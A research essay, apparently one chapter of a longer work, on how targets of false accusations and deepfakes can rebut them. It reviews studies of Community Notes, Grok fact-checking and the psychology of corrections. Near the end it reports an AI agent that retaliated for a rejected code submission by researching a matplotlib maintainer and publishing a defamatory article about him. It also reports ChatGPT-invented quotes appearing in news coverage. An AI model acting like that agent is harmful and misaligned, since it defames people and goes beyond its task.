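| From the first request to Grok to a displayed note, early 2026 (Wack and Warren) | 7.3 hours |

The mean in the first row is 65.7 hours, over four times the median, because some notes arrive days late. The last row counts the delay from when somebody questioned the post, not from when it was published, so it probably understates the full delay.

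A median of 15 hours is faster than the four days professional fact-checkers took in the 2022 midterms, but it is still slow for a viral post. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an estimate that a post has typically reached 80 per cent of its audience by the time a note appears, and a finding that only 13.5 per cent of helpful notes were in place by the post's half-life. Slaughter and colleagues' results also suggest that notes arrive late. If notes cut later reposts by 46 per cent and lifetime reposts by 12 per cent, roughly a quarter of the reposts were still to come when the note appeared.

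By eight the next morning, fifteen hours after DeRay Mckesson reposted the Pikesville clip, police had spent the night outside the principal's house.

The shares given so far leave out false posts that nobody wrote a note about. Wack, who also led the midterm study, and Warren counted some of these. X users often reply to a post by asking Grok, the platform's AI assistant, "is this true?" The researchers collected a random tenth of such requests from January and February 2026, which concerned 29,294 posts. They used Grok's verdicts to sort the posts into true and false, then checked which ones had notes in X's data release of 1 October, at least seven months after each post appeared.

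Only 7.0 per cent of the posts that Grok judged false displayed a note. Contributors had written notes calling 25.4 per cent of them misleading, and about a quarter of those posts ended up displaying a note. Most of the posts Grok judged false therefore had no displayed note because nobody had written a critical one.

The 7 per cent could be too high as an estimate for false posts in general, because someone had already doubted every post in this sample, and false posts that fool everyone who sees them probably get fewer notes. It could be too low because Wack and Warren had to leave out deleted posts, and people are more likely to delete a post after it gets a note. Grok's verdicts are also imperfect. When the researchers checked a sample, Perplexity, a rival AI system, agreed with 84 per cent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 per cent of its "false" ones.

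### A true denial cannot earn a note

Wack and Warren focused mainly on the posts that turned out to be true. Of the posts that got a clear verdict, Grok judged 51.4 per cent true, so people who doubt a post are about as likely to be doubting something accurate as something false. Community Notes can't correct people who wrongly doubt an accurate post. Contributors may write a note saying that a post is not misleading, but X never shows it to the public.

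Community Notes contributors wrote 2,981 notes in the sample confirming that a post was accurate, covering 1,557 posts. Raters were more likely to mark these notes helpful than notes calling a post misleading (60.6 per cent of ratings compared with 50.0). X stopped giving confirming notes a status in March 2022, saying that raters often dismissed them on the grounds that the tweet did not need a note. But when Wack and Warren checked the 2022 ratings, they found that raters gave this reason in 11.2 per cent of unhelpful ratings for confirming notes and 49.4 per cent of those for critical ones. X resumed the statuses later that year, except for "helpful", which it says it plans to allow too. Professional fact-checkers also publish few confirmations, with about 8 per cent of verdicts across 39 organisations being "true".

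While the recording is circulating, a falsely accused person needs a note under it, and the rules allow one. The gap matters when the target or a friend posts a denial, or shares the news that the police have cleared the target, and strangers reply that it's a cover-up. A contributor can write a note linking to the police statement, and raters on both sides can agree that the link settles the matter, but other readers will never see the note.

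Wack and Warren cite an experiment in which warnings on some false headlines made people more inclined to believe the headlines without warnings. Community Notes may have the same effect. If readers come to expect a note on anything false, an accusation without one will look more credible. About 93 per cent of the false posts in this study had no note.

X has some reason for caution. If a system could certify denials, people who really did what a recording shows would benefit from it, and their supporters would try to get those denials certified. Critical notes already appear on 1.6 per cent of the posts Grok judged true. Since true and false posts were about equally common, roughly one in five displayed notes was on a post Grok judged true. Some of those judgements will be wrong, and 37.4 per cent of the notes dealt with framing, context or details and did not dispute the main claim. Wack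 and Warren want confirming notes to meet the same standard as critical ones, and want researchers to test first whether confirming notes give readers too much confidence in posts that are accurate but misleading in context.

### Asking Grok

Grok is much faster than the volunteers, with a median reply time of 59 seconds. In Wack and Warren's sample, it gave about thirty answers for every post that displayed a note. It also answers whatever people ask about, so nobody has to decide first that a claim deserves attention.

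Grok's answers have a far smaller reach, because they appear under the question and not under the original post. Wack and Warren cite earlier research that found these answers often reach only small audiences. They also classified 24.4 per cent of requests to Grok as rhetorical or as containing no question, and some users tag Grok simply to mock the person who posted.

Wack and Warren report a test of Grok's accuracy by Renault and colleagues, who hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts. Grok-3, an earlier version, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 per cent of the time. On that evidence, Grok was about as reliable as another professional, but only on posts that a professional could investigate.

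Suppose a listener asks Grok whether the recording of Nadia, the invented accountant, is genuine. If the only material about her on the web is the accusation and the arguments about it, a search will return the accusation. The right answer is that nobody can tell yet. Grok gave a mixed verdict on 20.0 per cent of the posts it answered and declined to judge 2.1 per cent. Nobody has counted how many of the claims were impossible to check, so this may or may not be enough. Only 30.4 per cent of its replies named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8 per cent referred vaguely to reports or searches, so readers could not tell whether Grok had found independent evidence or many copies of the rumour.

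### AI-written notes

In July 2025 X began letting outsiders connect AI programs that write Community Notes, which humans still rate. Wu and colleagues tested how good such notes can be by giving 15 language models the posts that 1,268 health notes had been written for. X's raters had judged half of those notes helpful and half not helpful. In one set-up the models worked from sources that a human contributor had found. In the other they searched the web themselves, limited to what had been available to the human author at the time.

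A panel of AI judges then checked, in order, whether each note cited relevant evidence, represented it correctly and helped the reader. All but the smallest models beat the human writers on helpfulness, and the leading commercial models did better when they found their own sources. Only 73 per cent of the notes that X's raters had unanimously approved passed all three stages. Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy. Because the judges were also language models, some of the failures may be the judges' mistakes.

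If the conclusion holds, it is a problem for targets. An attacker can use a language model to write, in seconds, a smooth but false note disputing a truthful denial. The models' advantage in this test also came from finding published evidence, which is plentiful for vaccines but usually doesn't exist for a conversation in an office.

Adding writers does not solve the shortage of ratings. Contributors wrote about 34,000 notes a month in the first four years and nearly 90,000 a month in the period Laprevotte studied. Laprevotte argues that choosing among notes is now the main bottleneck.

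### Publishing by precedent

Many notes stall because too few people rate them, even though the people who rate them like them. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that were still waiting for more ratings and had passed every test of the main model except the 0.40 threshold. About a third would have passed if more raters had given them similar ratings. Among such notes at least 180 days old, 44.3 per cent received no ratings from established raters after the first day, and 68.8 per cent received none after the third.

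In November 2026 Laprevotte proposed to judge such notes against X's own past decisions. The rule records eight things about each note, four for each side of the opinion scale: how strongly raters supported it, how strongly they opposed it, how many rated it, and how many of those were far from the centre. It then publishes a note that meets all of these conditions:

- The note does at least as well on all eight measures as five notes that X has already published.
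- No note that X has rejected does at least as well as it on all eight.
- Its total support is worth about eight typical ratings.
- It would still qualify after one more rating of the most hostile kind.

Laprevotte replayed the 857,256 notes in the order people had written and rated them. The rule published 35,945 notes that X had not, which would increase the number of published notes by 39 per cent. Laprevotte checked the quality of these added notes using ratings from contributors to whom X had shown notes at random, because people who choose to rate a note often have a stake in the topic. Among clearly positive or negative ratings, 85.8 per cent were positive for the added notes, compared with 90.8 per cent for all the notes X published.

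For notes that both systems published, the rule published them a median of 0.9 hours sooner, which does little about a 15-hour delay. The rule would help more with notes that otherwise never appear, and could add a few about obscure people, provided that contributors on both sides have rated them.

In Laprevotte's simulations, the proposal also cut the share of targeted notes that a single established account could suppress, from 24.4 per cent under the existing system to 5.6 per cent. But the share that five accounts working together could push through rose from 4.0 to 17.7 per cent. The proposal would therefore make it harder for attackers to vote down a correction, but easier for them to get a false note placed under a target's truthful denial.

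Some accounts publicly ask their followers to vote down Community Notes. The Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes an account called Shadow of Ezra, which posted an unsupported claim that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine under the guise of vitamin injections. A note refuting the claim reached helpful status in about three hours. Shadow of Ezra then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and after about a day it lost that status. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused the change. The investigators found at least twenty other similar appeals.

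### The accounts that get corrected

A public correction may not discourage the accuser from posting again. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note appeared on one of their posts, and compared them with accounts whose notes had stayed hidden. The number of original posts fell by an estimated 0.1 per cent, with a margin of error of nearly 3 percentage points either way. The team also found no overall change in how much misleading material people posted.

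The quarter of accounts that had posted the most misleading material beforehand wrote 10.2 per cent more posts after the correction. They may also have written about 8 per cent more misleading posts, although the evidence for that is weaker. The team suggests that some posters may treat a correction as an attack on their identity and push back.

*Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (Bobek and Pröllochs, 2025) tracked the daily follower counts of 2,142 accounts around 3,516 posts, from a week before each post to two weeks after, and found no meaningful loss of followers when a Community Note appeared. Research reviewed by Mohammadi and colleagues found that accounts with small followings often gained followers after receiving a note.

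Bobek and Pröllochs studied only accounts with more than 500 followers, so their results apply to someone like Mckesson, who passed the clip on, and not to the anonymous sender who started it. An account created for a single attack has no followers to lose. A note can still lead to the deletion of the individual post, because people delete noted posts more often. It also increases anger in the replies by 13.2 per cent and moral outrage by 16.0 per cent. Some of that anger presumably falls on the poster, which a target may welcome, but it does not repair the target's reputation.

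### Meta and TikTok

The Pikesville clip spread on Instagram, TikTok and X, but in January 2024 only X had notes. Early in 2025, Meta announced that it would replace its American professional fact-checking programme with notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta's *Community Notes* page describes the same principle as X's.

Meta's Community Notes lacks much of what a target needs. Meta described the system in the Oversight Board's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), when it asked the Board, an independent body that reviews its content decisions, for advice on expanding the system abroad. Contributors cannot add notes to private posts, messages, Events, Dating or Marketplace. They therefore cannot add notes in a parents' group chat, where the people whose opinion matters most to an accused teacher may well hear the accusation. Every note must also include exactly one link, so a colleague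 whose only evidence is having known the target for ten years cannot write one.

Meta reported that it had published 6 per cent of proposed notes, according to Laprevotte, who cites the Oversight Board's opinion of March 2026. Laprevotte summarises the opinion as finding the system too slow and too open to manipulation to expand. The Board called its recommendations "necessarily conditional" because it lacked test results and detailed data on how the algorithm behaves. Outsiders cannot supply that information, as they can for X, because Meta's algorithm is not public. TikTok is testing a similar feature called Footnotes. Because each platform has its own system, a target needs a separate group of raters to agree on each one.

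### Raters and a little-known target

None of these studies separates accusations against private people from everything else, so we have to infer the answer from how the system works. Such accusations are also a small share of what people ask to have checked. In Wack and Warren's sample, 4.6 per cent of the answered requests concerned whether someone had said the words attributed to them, and 5 per cent whether an image, video or recording was genuine. Nearly all the rest were disputes over a stated fact.

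A rater who has never heard of Nadia has only the accusation, the note and the link to judge by. Her closest colleague's rating counts for no more than anyone else's. Friends who sign up on the day of the attack cannot write a note until they have earned the right by rating other people's notes. Contributors who know her might not see the post. If one does and writes a note, citing a source makes the note 2.33 times as likely to succeed, according to an estimate in Mohammadi and colleagues' review.

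Notes on attacks that reach few people may also get too few ratings. A note on a recording that half a million people hear will easily get 36 raters, but a note on one that circulates mainly among the staff and parents of one school may never get 12. The system therefore protects a private person best once the attack has spread widely enough to interest strangers, and by then most of the audience has heard it.

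The opinion scale is a separate problem because it reflects the disputes that divide X's raters, most of all politics. A clip of a principal making racist remarks touches on one of those disputes. If people on one side tend to believe such stories and people on the other tend to doubt them, the model will treat support for "this recording is fake" as a sign of the raters' politics, and the note's intercept will stay low even if the note is right. Wack and Warren's figures suggest how large this effect is. About a third of technology posts with any note displayed one (5.1 per cent of all posts out of 15.2), compared with about one in seven of those about politics and government (2.7 out of 20.2).

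Raters can judge some claims about a stranger, though. In the first week at Pikesville, a contributor could not have shown that the recording was fake, but could have written a note saying that the principal's union called the clip AI-generated and that the school district had not been able to confirm it. With a link to The Banner's report, anyone could have checked the note without judging the principal's character or trusting a friend's word. It would have been accurate on the first evening, even if the recording had later turned out to be genuine. How much it would have helped is uncertain, since The Banner's own readers took the union's explanation for an excuse.

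A more decisive note would have come too late to help much. X locks a note's status two weeks after it is written, so a note from 17 January 2024 that was still waiting for ratings at the end of that month would have stayed hidden permanently. The police did not announce their findings until 25 April. A contributor could have written a new note that day linking to the police statement, but Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that the later a note is written, the less likely it is to reach helpful status. By then, hardly anyone would still have been looking at the post.

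## Whether a rebuttal undoes the belief, and whether friends are believed

Once a rebuttal reaches people who believed the falsehood, its success depends on how many of them it persuades, which is *p* in the containment model. Researchers have measured something close to *p* in many experiments, mostly with false claims about health and politics. They have also measured how people feel about an accused person after accepting that the accusation was false, which the model leaves out.

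### Corrections from ordinary users

In the Indian experiment with invented group chats, Badrinathan and Chauchard found that a reply disputing a rumour substantially reduced belief in it, whether or not the reply cited a source. This held even for rumours tied to people's group identities, and partisan loyalty did not consistently weaken the effect. The finding matters for a target accused of racism or religious hatred, because listeners may feel their own group is under attack.

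The results in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* are much weaker. In March 2021, researchers showed 1,000 people in each of three countries nine real Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false. Some participants saw short comments disputing four of the false posts, either alone or with a link to a news organisation's fact-check. Everyone rated the claims from 0 (not at all accurate) to 3 (very accurate). The table gives the change in the average rating of the false claims.

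| Country | Comment alone | Comment with a fact-check link |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Brazil | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| India | −0.08 | −0.16 |

Only the Indian result with a link was statistically significant, partly because many participants did not believe the posts in the first place. The reported percentages imply an average belief rating, without any correction, of about 0.85 out of 3 in the United Kingdom and about 1.5 in India. A convincing fake recording would create more belief for a rebuttal to remove.

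Experiments on health claims have had mixed results on whether corrections from ordinary users work. In *See Something, Say Something*, Bode and Vraga (2018) put a false claim about the Zika virus into a simulated Facebook feed, and corrections reduced false beliefs whether they came from an algorithm or from other users. In an earlier experiment, however, Vraga and Bode found that a single correction from another user made no difference, while one from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did. In comparisons between studies, corrections from experts also work better. But experiments that change only the name on the correction tend to find that its content matters more, and in one of these, by Vraga and Bode (2021), anonymous Facebook users did about as well as the World Health Organization. The importance of content only partly helps a target's friends, because they can say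 little except that they know the target.

The wording seems to matter less. In *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe*, Martel, Mosleh and Rand (2021) corrected 2,228 people who had said they would share a false story. Some corrections were blunt and others hedged, and some were detailed and others brief, but neither difference had much effect on whether people accepted the correction. Friends need to be careful about reposting the falsehood to condemn it, because audiences take sharing as endorsement, according to Vraga and Bode (2025) in *Correcting What's True*.

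Pooling the experiments has not settled how much corrections help on average. Chan and Albarracín combined 75 studies of false claims about science and estimated that corrections improved beliefs by 0.11 standard deviations, with a margin of error that included zero. An effect of that size would make the average corrected person more accurate than about 54 per cent of uncorrected people, compared with 50 per cent if corrections had no effect. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, reject Chan and Albarracín's conclusion and argue that corrections work. An earlier analysis of 65 studies, which the psychology news site PsyPost (2018) reported, found that political falsehoods were harder to correct than health ones.

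Professional fact-checks of political claims can still clearly reduce false belief. Coppock et al. (2023) tested false stories from the 2020 American election about two weeks after each one appeared. The stories raised false belief by an average of 4.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the fact-checks lowered it by 10.5. Two-thirds of that reduction remained after a week, and half after more than two weeks. The effect of user comments may fade faster or be easier to overturn. *The Power of the Crowd*, a short academic book on social correction, attributes their influence to people leaning towards whatever they read last, and finds little sign of careful thought. If so, an accuser who replies after the target's friend may undo much of the friend's effect.

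Nearly all the falsehoods in these experiments concern medicine, science or public affairs, which a reader can look up, unlike a private conversation. The experiments therefore probably overstate how many believers a friend would persuade just by saying "she never said that", but the target has the advantage that few listeners have held the belief for long.

### What is left after people accept the correction

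Psychologists first studied the continued influence effect with invented accidents. Participants read about a warehouse fire and learn that somebody had stored flammable materials carelessly. Later they learn that this was untrue. When asked why the fire spread so fast, many still mention the flammable materials, even though they remember the retraction.

One explanation is that people build a mental model of the event, and the retraction removes its central piece without replacing it. People prefer a complete but incorrect story to a correct one with a gap. In support of this, telling participants that arson caused the fire can remove the effect. Another explanation is that the false detail comes to mind automatically, while remembering that it was false takes effort.

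The first explanation would partly account for the weakness of the early denial at Pikesville. A listener told only "He did not say that" still has a recording and no idea where it came from. When the police later arrested Darien, they gave people a culprit, a motive and a method.

The political scientist Emily Thorson found a similar effect on opinions of people in three experiments, reported in *Belief Echoes* (2016). Negative claims continued to shape attitudes after participants had accepted that the claims were false, even when the correction came immediately. Thorson argues that this can happen automatically, because the bad feeling remains after the claim is rejected, or through deliberate reasoning. For example, a person might decide that a candidate who attracts such accusations probably has something else to hide.

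Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024) measured this more precisely in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*. They invented 27 political candidates, each with a photograph, a short biography and two mock social media posts. For a third of the candidates, the first post accused them of misconduct, such as bribery, racism or sexual harassment, and the second refuted the accusation. Another third faced an accusation without a refutation, and the rest had two neutral posts. Each refutation appeared under the blurred logo of a reputable news source and explained how a misunderstanding or deliberate fabrication had led to the accusation.

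The refutations reversed much of the damage. In the first experiment, with 437 participants, an unanswered accusation lowered a candidate's rating by 1.29 standard deviations from its starting point, compared with 0.39 for a refuted one. But people still rated the cleared candidates 0.56 standard deviations below those whom nobody had accused. That gap shrank by about half within 30 minutes, and in the second experiment a gap remained after two days. Participants were also less likely to vote for a cleared candidate.

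Forgetting does not explain this, because the cleared candidates still got lower ratings from participants who correctly remembered all the posts they had seen about them. Memory did differ, though: after two days, people remembered the accusations better than neutral posts, but the refutations no better. The effect on ratings was larger among people who said they trusted their intuition, younger people and those who knew less about how digital media work. Democrats and Republicans did not differ. The refutations already explained where the accusation came from, so providing that explanation cannot be a complete remedy when the story is about a person.

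### Strangers and acquaintances

Studies of ordinary people give a more hopeful picture than studies of politicians. In *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025), participants read 27 statements about a man called John, supposedly from four of his acquaintances. Most were trivial, such as that John likes singing in the car. In the first experiment, with 301 people, one statement said that John had an affair with his best friend's wife, and a retraction followed a few statements later. In two of the three experiments, which used different accusations, participants who had seen the retraction thought as well of John as people who had never read the accusation. In the other, the accusation still had some influence on what participants thought of him.

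In an earlier experiment by Ecker and Rodricks, participants who read that a university student had slapped his girlfriend also fully revised their opinion of him when they learned that he had not. But a false diagnosis of schizophrenia or depression continued to count against a patient after its retraction. Mickelberg and colleagues suggest that the effect of a retracted claim may last longer when the claim fits what people already believe about a group. Thorson's work gives this some support. When participants read that a candidate had taken donations from a convicted felon, the damage persisted after the correction only if the candidate belonged to the party they opposed.

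A false accusation would then do its most lasting harm to someone the audience already half suspects. The former pupil who remembered Eiswert as harsher on Black students would find the Pikesville clip easier to believe, and harder to forget, than the colleague who remembered him defending a diversity programme would.

The experiments also differ in how much participants knew about the person. Cohen's team gave them a short biography and two posts about each of many candidates, so the accusation was one of the few things they knew. Participants in the other study had more than 20 harmless facts about John. Coppock's team, who studied real politicians, found that the false stories and the fact-checks each had at most a very small effect on how people felt about them. The comparisons are loose because the studies differ in many other ways, but they suggest that a corrected accusation has less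 lingering effect when the audience knows a lot about the target. For a private person, colleagues of ten years would have that knowledge, while a future employer who finds the accusation through a search would be closer to Cohen's participants.

The retraction in the experiments with John also came from the researchers, and participants had no reason to doubt it. People have more reason to doubt a rebuttal from the target's union or best friend.

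### "Allegedly", and warnings that a video is fake

A listener may also know from the start that an accusation is doubtful, because a news report uses the word "alleged" or a platform labels the video. Baum, Rabovsky and colleagues (2018), in *Clear judgments based on unclear evidence*, tested whether such caution protects the accused. They showed 32 German participants the faces of 64 strangers and played a recorded sentence about each. Half the sentences were neutral. A quarter stated something terrible as fact, such as that a woman had drowned her baby, and a quarter presented the same kind of claim as gossip, with phrases such as "people say" or "allegedly".

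After learning the faces, participants disliked the people described in gossip as much as those described in factual sentences, and called them negative about as often. Their brain activity also showed the same emotional response to both. A second experiment found the same results, and found them for favourable gossip too.

However, words such as "allegedly" lowered trust only slightly. When Baum's team asked 38 other people to rate the trustworthiness of the negative sentences from 1 to 11, the facts averaged 6.7 and the gossip 5.7. The task also offered participants only two verdicts, "negative" and "neutral", so they could not answer that they did not know. Still, school districts and newspapers use this sort of wording when they have not decided what is true, and the study gives little reason to expect it to protect anyone.

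A clear warning that a video is fake doesn't always stop it from influencing people. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, by Clark and Lewandowsky, reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. They watched deepfakes, which are realistic videos made with AI, of a person seeming to confess to a crime or a moral failing. Although the researchers had warned them that the video was fake, many participants relied on it when judging the person's guilt. This was true even of participants who believed the warning.

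One of these videos resembles the kind of fake that might ruin a career. The supplement to an earlier version, Clark and Lewandowsky's *Seeing is Believing*, describes a fictional local politician called John Carter sitting in a bar with a glass of wine. He speaks quietly to someone off camera over the noise of other drinkers, and the clip begins and ends abruptly, as though cut from a longer secret recording.

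Participants had to judge a fictional man's guilt with almost no other information about him, so they may have assumed that the researchers included the video of his confession because it was relevant. A parent at a school knows other things about the principal and isn't trying to please a researcher. The experiments show that a label does not cancel a video's effect, but for these reasons they are a poor guide to how much suspicion would remain in a real community.

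Deepfakes can also damage a person's reputation when viewers don't find them very believable. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment in the United States and the Netherlands in which participants found the fake videos far less believable than genuine material but still thought worse of the politicians in them. *Can we undo our first impressions*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, explains that after people stop believing a false first impression of someone, photographs of that person often still trigger spontaneous reactions that match it.

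Like Sharon in Pikesville, all these people would count as persuaded in the containment model. That may be enough for a target who needs a finding from a court or disciplinary panel. But a job candidate also needs people to like and trust them, and a rebuttal can fully convince people of the facts without fully restoring their liking and trust.

### Corrections from people one knows

Drew Margolin, a communication researcher at Cornell University, led a study of whether people accept corrections more readily from those they know. His team collected exchanges on Twitter in which one user answered another with a link to a fact-checking site and the person corrected then replied. According to 1Cademy's *Political fact-checking on Twitter* (2021), a set of reader's notes on the study, the people corrected accepted 59 per cent of the 229 corrections in the sample. The rate depended on who followed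 whom.

| Connection between the two users | Corrections accepted |
|---|---|
| Neither follows the other | 39% |
| Only the person corrected follows the corrector | 64% |
| Each follows the other | 73% |
| Only the corrector follows the person corrected | 79% |

People also replied to more of the corrections from mutual followers (44 per cent) than of those from strangers (24 per cent). If the acceptance rates applied to all of these replies, about 32 in 100 corrections from mutual followers would have led to a public admission, compared with about 9 in 100 from strangers.

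Margolin explains the difference by saying that people "don't want to look foolish in front of their friends", according to Newswise's *Twitter followers use friendships to fight fake news*. That gives people a reason to admit an error in public, even if they haven't changed their minds. Someone who ignores a stranger's correction may also privately accept it. Margolin told Poynter (2017) that the study includes only people who were willing to say they were wrong, and that it does not show whether they shared fewer falsehoods afterwards. The team also did not assign correctors at random. People may correct a friend only when they expect the friend to take it well, which would raise the acceptance rate even if friendship made no one more persuasive.

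Users in the study accepted corrections of political rumours less often than corrections of other rumours, but friendship seemed to matter more than politics. This suggests that a correction from a friend could help even against a politically divisive accusation.

Margolin's team, though, measured the connection between the corrector and the person corrected. A friend of the target who replies under a stranger's post is a stranger to the person who posted it, so the 39 per cent figure for strangers applies. Even that may be too high, because the Twitter users had a fact-checker's article to link to and usually had no personal stake in the rumour.

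Some evidence suggests that people allow for a speaker's motives. *Psychological adaptations for assessing gossip veracity* (Hess and Hagen, 2006) reports four experiments in which participants believed gossip less when the gossiper and the target were rivals, and more when it came from several sources, especially independent ones. The experiments did not test friends who defend a target, but by the same reasoning people would discount a loyal friend's praise as they discount a rival's criticism.

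The example of Nadia, the invented accountant, shows how large the discount could be. As before, her manager thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the recording is genuine. A close friend would be 95 per cent likely to defend her if she were innocent and, out of loyalty, 80 per cent likely if she were guilty, so the friend's defence should lower the manager's estimate only from 60 to 56 per cent. A colleague who has never liked Nadia would be 40 per cent likely to say the recording cannot be real if she were innocent, and 4 per cent likely if she were guilty. If that colleague says so, the manager's estimate should fall from 60 to 13 per cent.

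Several friends could together persuade the manager more than one could. If ten friends like the first one made up their minds independently, their combined defence would lower the manager's belief in the accusation to 21 per cent. But friends who all heard the story from Nadia are not independent, and a manager who notices ten similar messages on the same morning might give them little more weight than one.

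Someone who knows both people can judge the friend's defence better than a stranger can. The manager may know that this friend is blunt and has criticised Nadia before, in which case the defence should count for much more than it does in the calculation. Loyalty therefore reduces a defender's credibility least among the target's own colleagues, and most among strangers, who make up nearly all of the exposed audience.

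### When guilty people also blame AI

Another weakness of the target's own denial is that a guilty person would give the same one. As fakes become familiar, people who did something wrong can claim that the evidence against them is fake, a problem the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022 to test whether the tactic works. Each participant read about or watched a real politician making embarrassing remarks. The four politicians, two from each party, had all left office. Some participants then saw a false statement, written by the researchers but attributed to the politician, claiming that the report was misleading or that the video was a deepfake. One version stressed that nobody can be sure what is true any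 more, and another blamed the politician's opponents.

The lie worked against written reports, raising support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations in the version about uncertainty and by 0.21 in the one that blamed opponents. In the first experiment, the share of people opposing the politician fell from 44 per cent to between 32 and 34 per cent. The lie did better than silence or an apology, and at least as well as a plain denial. Even supporters of the other party softened a little towards the politician.

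False claims of fakery mostly failed against video. Only one of four comparisons showed a gain, of 0.14 standard deviations, when politicians blamed their opponents just after the 2022 elections. Schiff and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including greater awareness of deepfakes. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 per cent in the first experiment to 8 per cent in the one that found the gain. *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes*, a Brookings article on the research, suggests that such claims may become more effective as awareness grows.

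These experiments are about liars, but they also show what an honest target can expect. Participants could not know that the denials were false, so a true denial in the same words should have had about the same effect. In the experiment with the clearest question about belief, 44 per cent of people who read a report with no denial thought the politician had made the remarks, compared with 35 or 36 per cent of those who also read a denial. A denial with nothing to back it up therefore persuaded about one believer in five.

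With *p* at 0.2 instead of 0.5, containment in the model's starting case falls from 950 people to 680. Even 680 may be optimistic, since the other experiments, which asked about belief less precisely, found no clear change. The outlook is worse for a target on video. Schiff and colleagues remark that public figures who have to rebut real deepfakes may find "there is no truth-teller's dividend either". They did not test sound recordings like the one at Pikesville, and it is hard to predict which result would apply, because a listener hears the voice, as with video, but does not see the speaker.

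Discounting a denial can be fair. Suppose that half of all damaging recordings are fake and that every innocent target says so. If only one guilty person in ten also blames AI, a recording has a 9 per cent chance of being genuine after the target's denial. If nine guilty people in ten do, the chance is 47 per cent, so the denial is almost no evidence that the recording is fake. The chance also depends on how common fakes are. If only one recording in ten is fake, and nine guilty people in ten blame AI, the recording is still 89 per cent likely to be genuine after a denial. The readers who took the Pikesville union's statement for an excuse may have been reasoning this way, and in January 2024 few of them would have come across a cloned voice used against a school principal.

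If everybody discounted denials in this way, guilty politicians would gain very little by lying, but in the experiments they gained a fair amount. So many participants were apparently still giving denials the benefit of the doubt, which also helps honest targets. Each guilty person who uses the excuse successfully makes it less believable for the next person, guilty or not.

Politicians are an imperfect model for a teacher or an accountant because they have supporters who want a reason to keep supporting them. The version of the denial that blamed opponents had its largest effect, 0.28 standard deviations, on members of the politician's own party. A teacher's colleagues may want to believe a denial for similar reasons, but a stranger who hears the clip has no such motive.

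Evidence that a guilty person could rarely produce would restore the force of a true denial. Suppose again that half of such recordings are fake, and that every innocent target can obtain a forensic report that finds signs of editing, but only one guilty person in fifty can. A listener who trusts the report should then put the chance that the recording is genuine at about 2 per cent. But innocent targets cannot always get such a report, and listeners may suspect that the expert was paid to find signs of editing.

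## What cheap AI fabrication changes

In February 2026, an AI agent accused Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib volunteer, of prejudice. He could back up his denial because the discussion in which he had turned down the agent's code was public. Most targets will have less evidence, and AI weakens their position in other ways too.

### An article by an AI agent

The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people leave an AI program working unattended on their own computers. Shambaugh explains that closing its submission was routine, because Matplotlib requires a human who understands the code to vouch for each one. He had also set that task aside to give beginners practice. The agent searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and the web for personal details, then responded with an article of about 1,100 words. The article mixed one accurate fact,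 that he had turned the code down because an AI agent had submitted it, with invented details and guesses about his motives.

Shambaugh calls himself a "uniquely well-prepared first target". He recognised the author as an AI agent, so he did not fear an obsessive human coming after him. He had already removed his personal information from data brokers, and he could spare several hours that day to draft a reply, which he published on 12 February. The agent later posted an apology but left the article online.

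In his first post, Shambaugh called the attack "ineffectual" but warned that it would work today against the right person. In his second he called it "effective", because a quarter of comments sided with the agent. By the third, a week after the attack, he thought his own account had prevailed "for now". These judgments are consistent if they concern different audiences. The article failed to get the agent's code into matplotlib, whose maintainers decided the change was not worth making anyway. It did better with strangers, whose approval Shambaugh did not need to keep his role.

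On Friday 13 February, the technology site Ars Technica covered the story and attributed sentences to Shambaugh's blog that he had never written. The reporter said he had been ill and rushing, and had mistaken ChatGPT's paraphrase of the blog for the original, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. Ken Fisher, the editor-in-chief, called this "a serious failure of our standards" in Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026). The site later fired the reporter, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*.

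The invented sentences expressed views close to Shambaugh's own, so they did him little direct harm. The retraction was a bigger risk. Some readers took it to mean that the facts about the attack were wrong, and he asked the site to restore the article and say exactly which part was wrong. A mistake in someone else's friendly coverage can make a target's rebuttal less credible.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days after the article and described the project as a "social experiment". The operator claimed not to have ordered the article or read it beforehand. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology, "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you". Shambaugh thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without instructions to attack him, a 20 per cent chance that the operator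 directed or approved the article, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. Part of his evidence is a record of 59 hours of continuous activity, with the article published eight hours after it began.

Others were less sure that the agent had acted alone. 404 Media wrote at the time that nobody could tell from public information. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* pointed to a fill-in-the-blanks template on the agent's blog, which suggested that somebody had told it what to write. The operator admitted telling the agent to blog often about its work. Whether it acted alone affects who is to blame, but an employer who searches for Shambaugh's name will find the same article either way.

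### How the case became famous

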